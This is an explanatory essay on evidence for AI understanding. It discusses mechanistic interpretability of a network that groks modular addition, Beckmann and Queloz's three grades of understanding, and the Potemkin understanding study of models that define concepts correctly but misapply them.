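In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do modular addition and recovered nearly the whole procedure it learned. Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. The network used 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 is 13.

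The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers to add and kept the rest to test it. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the test pairs, as expected if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this "grokking".

Memorization can't explain success on thousands of new sums, but it isn't obvious what does. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, as follows:

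1. It places each number at a point on a circle, by representing the sine and cosine of an angle. It does this for several circles at once. On circle $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.
2. It combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as this one, where $x$ and $y$ are the angles of $a$ and $b$ on one of the circles:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

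3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is approximately a weighted sum of

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

over the different circles, and the answer with the highest score wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 55 + 71, this happens on every circle when $c$ is 13. If the network used only the circle on which the numbers go round once, 13 would score 1 and 14 would score about 0.998, so a small error could lead to the wrong answer. The main network in the study used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

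The best evidence that the network works this way comes from deleting parts of its calculation. The network's error rose sharply when the researchers removed the contribution of any one of the five circles, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five. The rest of the computation had therefore been adding to the error.

The researchers could then trace how the procedure had developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the circular method, though its results on new sums hardly improved. After that, a training rule that penalizes large weights removed most of what it had memorized, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. So for thousands of passes, an examiner who looked only at the answers would have missed a general method already forming inside the network.

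The result is limited because analyzing one tiny network on one task took Nanda and colleagues a great deal of manual work, and other networks solve the same task differently. Some average the positions of the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint's direction from the centre depends on the sum, but when the points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives little information. Researchers call these networks "pizzas" and those that add angles "clocks".

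In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in the networks likewise narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. The groups are only approximate, because 113 is prime and doesn't divide evenly. McCracken and colleagues found the same pattern in networks of different designs and depths.

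Whether two networks have learned the same principle depends on how generally one describes what they do. But the general and the specific description both rule out a memorized table, the possibility the sceptic most wanted to exclude.

### Three grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the network has a kind of understanding of modular addition, the highest of three grades they distinguish. They start from the idea that to understand is to grasp connections, and they look for such connections inside models.

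At the lowest grade, *conceptual understanding*, a model connects the many ways one thing can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, researchers found an internal feature that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input named it, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. The feature was most strongly active only for that bridge, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This false answer confirmed that the feature affects the model's output.

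A model with *state-of-the-world understanding* connects such features into facts, for example by linking the bridge to San Francisco. It may also track changes, as the network trained on Othello moves did with the board. That network's record of the board seems to matter less in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then.

*Principled understanding* is finding a rule that unifies many facts. The main example is the modular-addition network. Beckmann and Queloz say its procedure meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on true facts about angles, brings thousands of sums under one rule and works for sums that weren't in the training data.

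An ordinary clock raises a problem for this claim. If you set the hour hand to 9 and turn it forward by five hours, it points to 2. The clock embodies much the same principle as the network, yet nobody would say that it understands why 9 + 5 is 2 on its dial. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network learned the rule from examples, whereas a clockmaker built it into the clock. But if someone copied the network onto a new machine, the copy would not have learned the rule from examples, and it would be odd to say that only the original understands.

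The network also has few of the abilities on Hills's list. It can work out new sums, but it can't follow or give an explanation of them. It also doesn't appear to have any belief about what explains its answers, which Khalifa would require. It is closest to what Lipton had in mind, although the person watching the orrery, unlike the network, could wonder why Mars turns back. "Principled understanding" is therefore best taken as a technical term. The term is still informative, because it would not apply to a network that had memorized the table.

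Beckmann and Queloz draw a more cautious conclusion about large language models. They describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms in these models, with general procedures running alongside shortcuts and memorized text. Researchers have found a part of one model that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other parts that respond to the argument's content can override it. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions.

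In one experiment, researchers partly separated the mechanisms by removing weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model then became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage in front of it nearly as well as before. This suggests that the general procedures are real and to some extent distinct from the memorized material. However, a user can't tell from this result whether a particular answer came from those procedures or from memory.

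People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike these systems, can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. Many people rarely do this, but the ability explains why we trust someone more on new questions once she has shown that she works from principles.

They also distinguish applying a rule learned in training from finding a new one on the spot. Their test for the second ability is ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles on which language models still did poorly at the time of writing. A high score on such puzzles is good evidence that a model can find unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't show what kind of mechanism finds them.

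### Correct definitions and wrong examples

The pottery expert can apply the word "Toltec" but can't explain how she does it, whereas a language model may explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. Asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. The paper names this kind of failure after the sham villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

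"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" compares testing a model to examining a student. A teacher can test a student's grasp of haiku with a few questions because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haiku too. The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid uses, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on those questions agrees with it everywhere. If language models can misinterpret concepts in ways that no human does, they may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong, so passing an exam that works for people would be little evidence that a model understands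 the concept.

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models gave one 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being one.

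They also ran two automatic checks, for which they added two more models. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify its own work. In the second, it wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its answers. A Claude model, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected this answer when grading it.

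| Test | Reported rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Disagreeing with its own example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Disagreeing with its own graded answer | 0.62 | 31% |

The two columns differ because the researchers doubled the failure rate wherever guessing would be right half the time, so that 1 means no better than guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, halves the figures for the automatic checks to undo this. The doubling is legitimate if readers remember what it means, but someone who sees "0.62" may well think the models contradicted themselves most of the time.

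A more serious weakness is that the study doesn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. It presents some mistakes as ones that nobody who understood the concept would make, and some of these examples are convincing. But plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one, and sensible people could dispute how the experts labeled psychological biases in posts from an online forum. The study shows that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can apply a concept, but without a human failure rate, it can't show how much stronger that evidence would be for a person.

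Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the complaint that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding it. In a further analysis, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly, which improved its later results only modestly. They counted the model as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more questions. If that means getting all ten right, the standard is demanding, since a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it on only about 35% of attempts.

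They also conclude that the failures come from incoherence, with models holding conflicting notions of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o, which disagreed with its own examples 32% of the time. It doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason before answering, which disagreed with its own examples only about 2% of the time but still produced faulty ones 39% of the time. R1 seems either to have applied some concepts wrongly but consistently or to have disagreed with its human graders. Some mistakes about rhyme may have a simpler cause, since models receive words as chunks of text and not as sounds, but that wouldn't explain the mistakes about game theory.

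Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study on the models of 2026, so it is unknown how often they fail in this way. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gives related evidence from newer models, which were set the same task in formal terms and in scientific ones. In the formal version, Claude Opus 4.8 found the target answer every time, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 92% of cases, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 73%. The scientific framing affected the Claude models more than the GPT models, although the Claude models had mostly done better on the formal version. These results don't show that any of the models can define a concept but not use it, but they do suggest that even for recent models, success with one form of a problem is limited evidence about another.

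### How much understanding to attribute

To say that a system understands can be a modest claim or an ambitious one, and different evidence supports each.

| Evidence | What it supports | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on familiar questions | The system is reliable on such questions | Any general method |
| Success on new cases that it could not have memorized | It has a method that generalizes | Knowledge of which method, and where it fails |
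| An internal feature that tracks one thing and changes the output when researchers alter it | Conceptual understanding, in Beckmann and Queloz's technical sense | Connections to facts and principles |
| A procedure that researchers have recovered and tested by removing its parts | Principled understanding, in the same sense | Any grasp of why the procedure works |
| A correct explanation in words | It can produce the explanation | The ability to apply it |
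| Explanations and predictions that change together, and correctly, when the case changes | The abilities on Hills's list | Belief, if the system has none |

The last row describes the most important evidence for saying literally that a system understands why something happens. Suppose a chatbot explains that damp bowls crack because the water in them turns to steam. The potter can ask what will happen to a damp bowl if she keeps the kiln just below the boiling point of water for a day before heating it further. A chatbot that understands its explanation should predict that the bowl will survive, and should say that this is because it will dry out first. If it predicts a crack, or predicts survival but can't connect this to the steam, its explanation wasn't guiding its predictions.

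She can ask all this without knowing how the chatbot works, and a long run of good answers to unfamiliar questions would be strong evidence that it understands. If researchers also found an internal feature for dampness, and altering it changed both the prediction and the explanation in the right way, it would be hard to argue that the chatbot had only memorized what potters say. A sceptic could still deny that it believes any of this, but that objection would apply equally to a chatbot whose workings everyone could explain.
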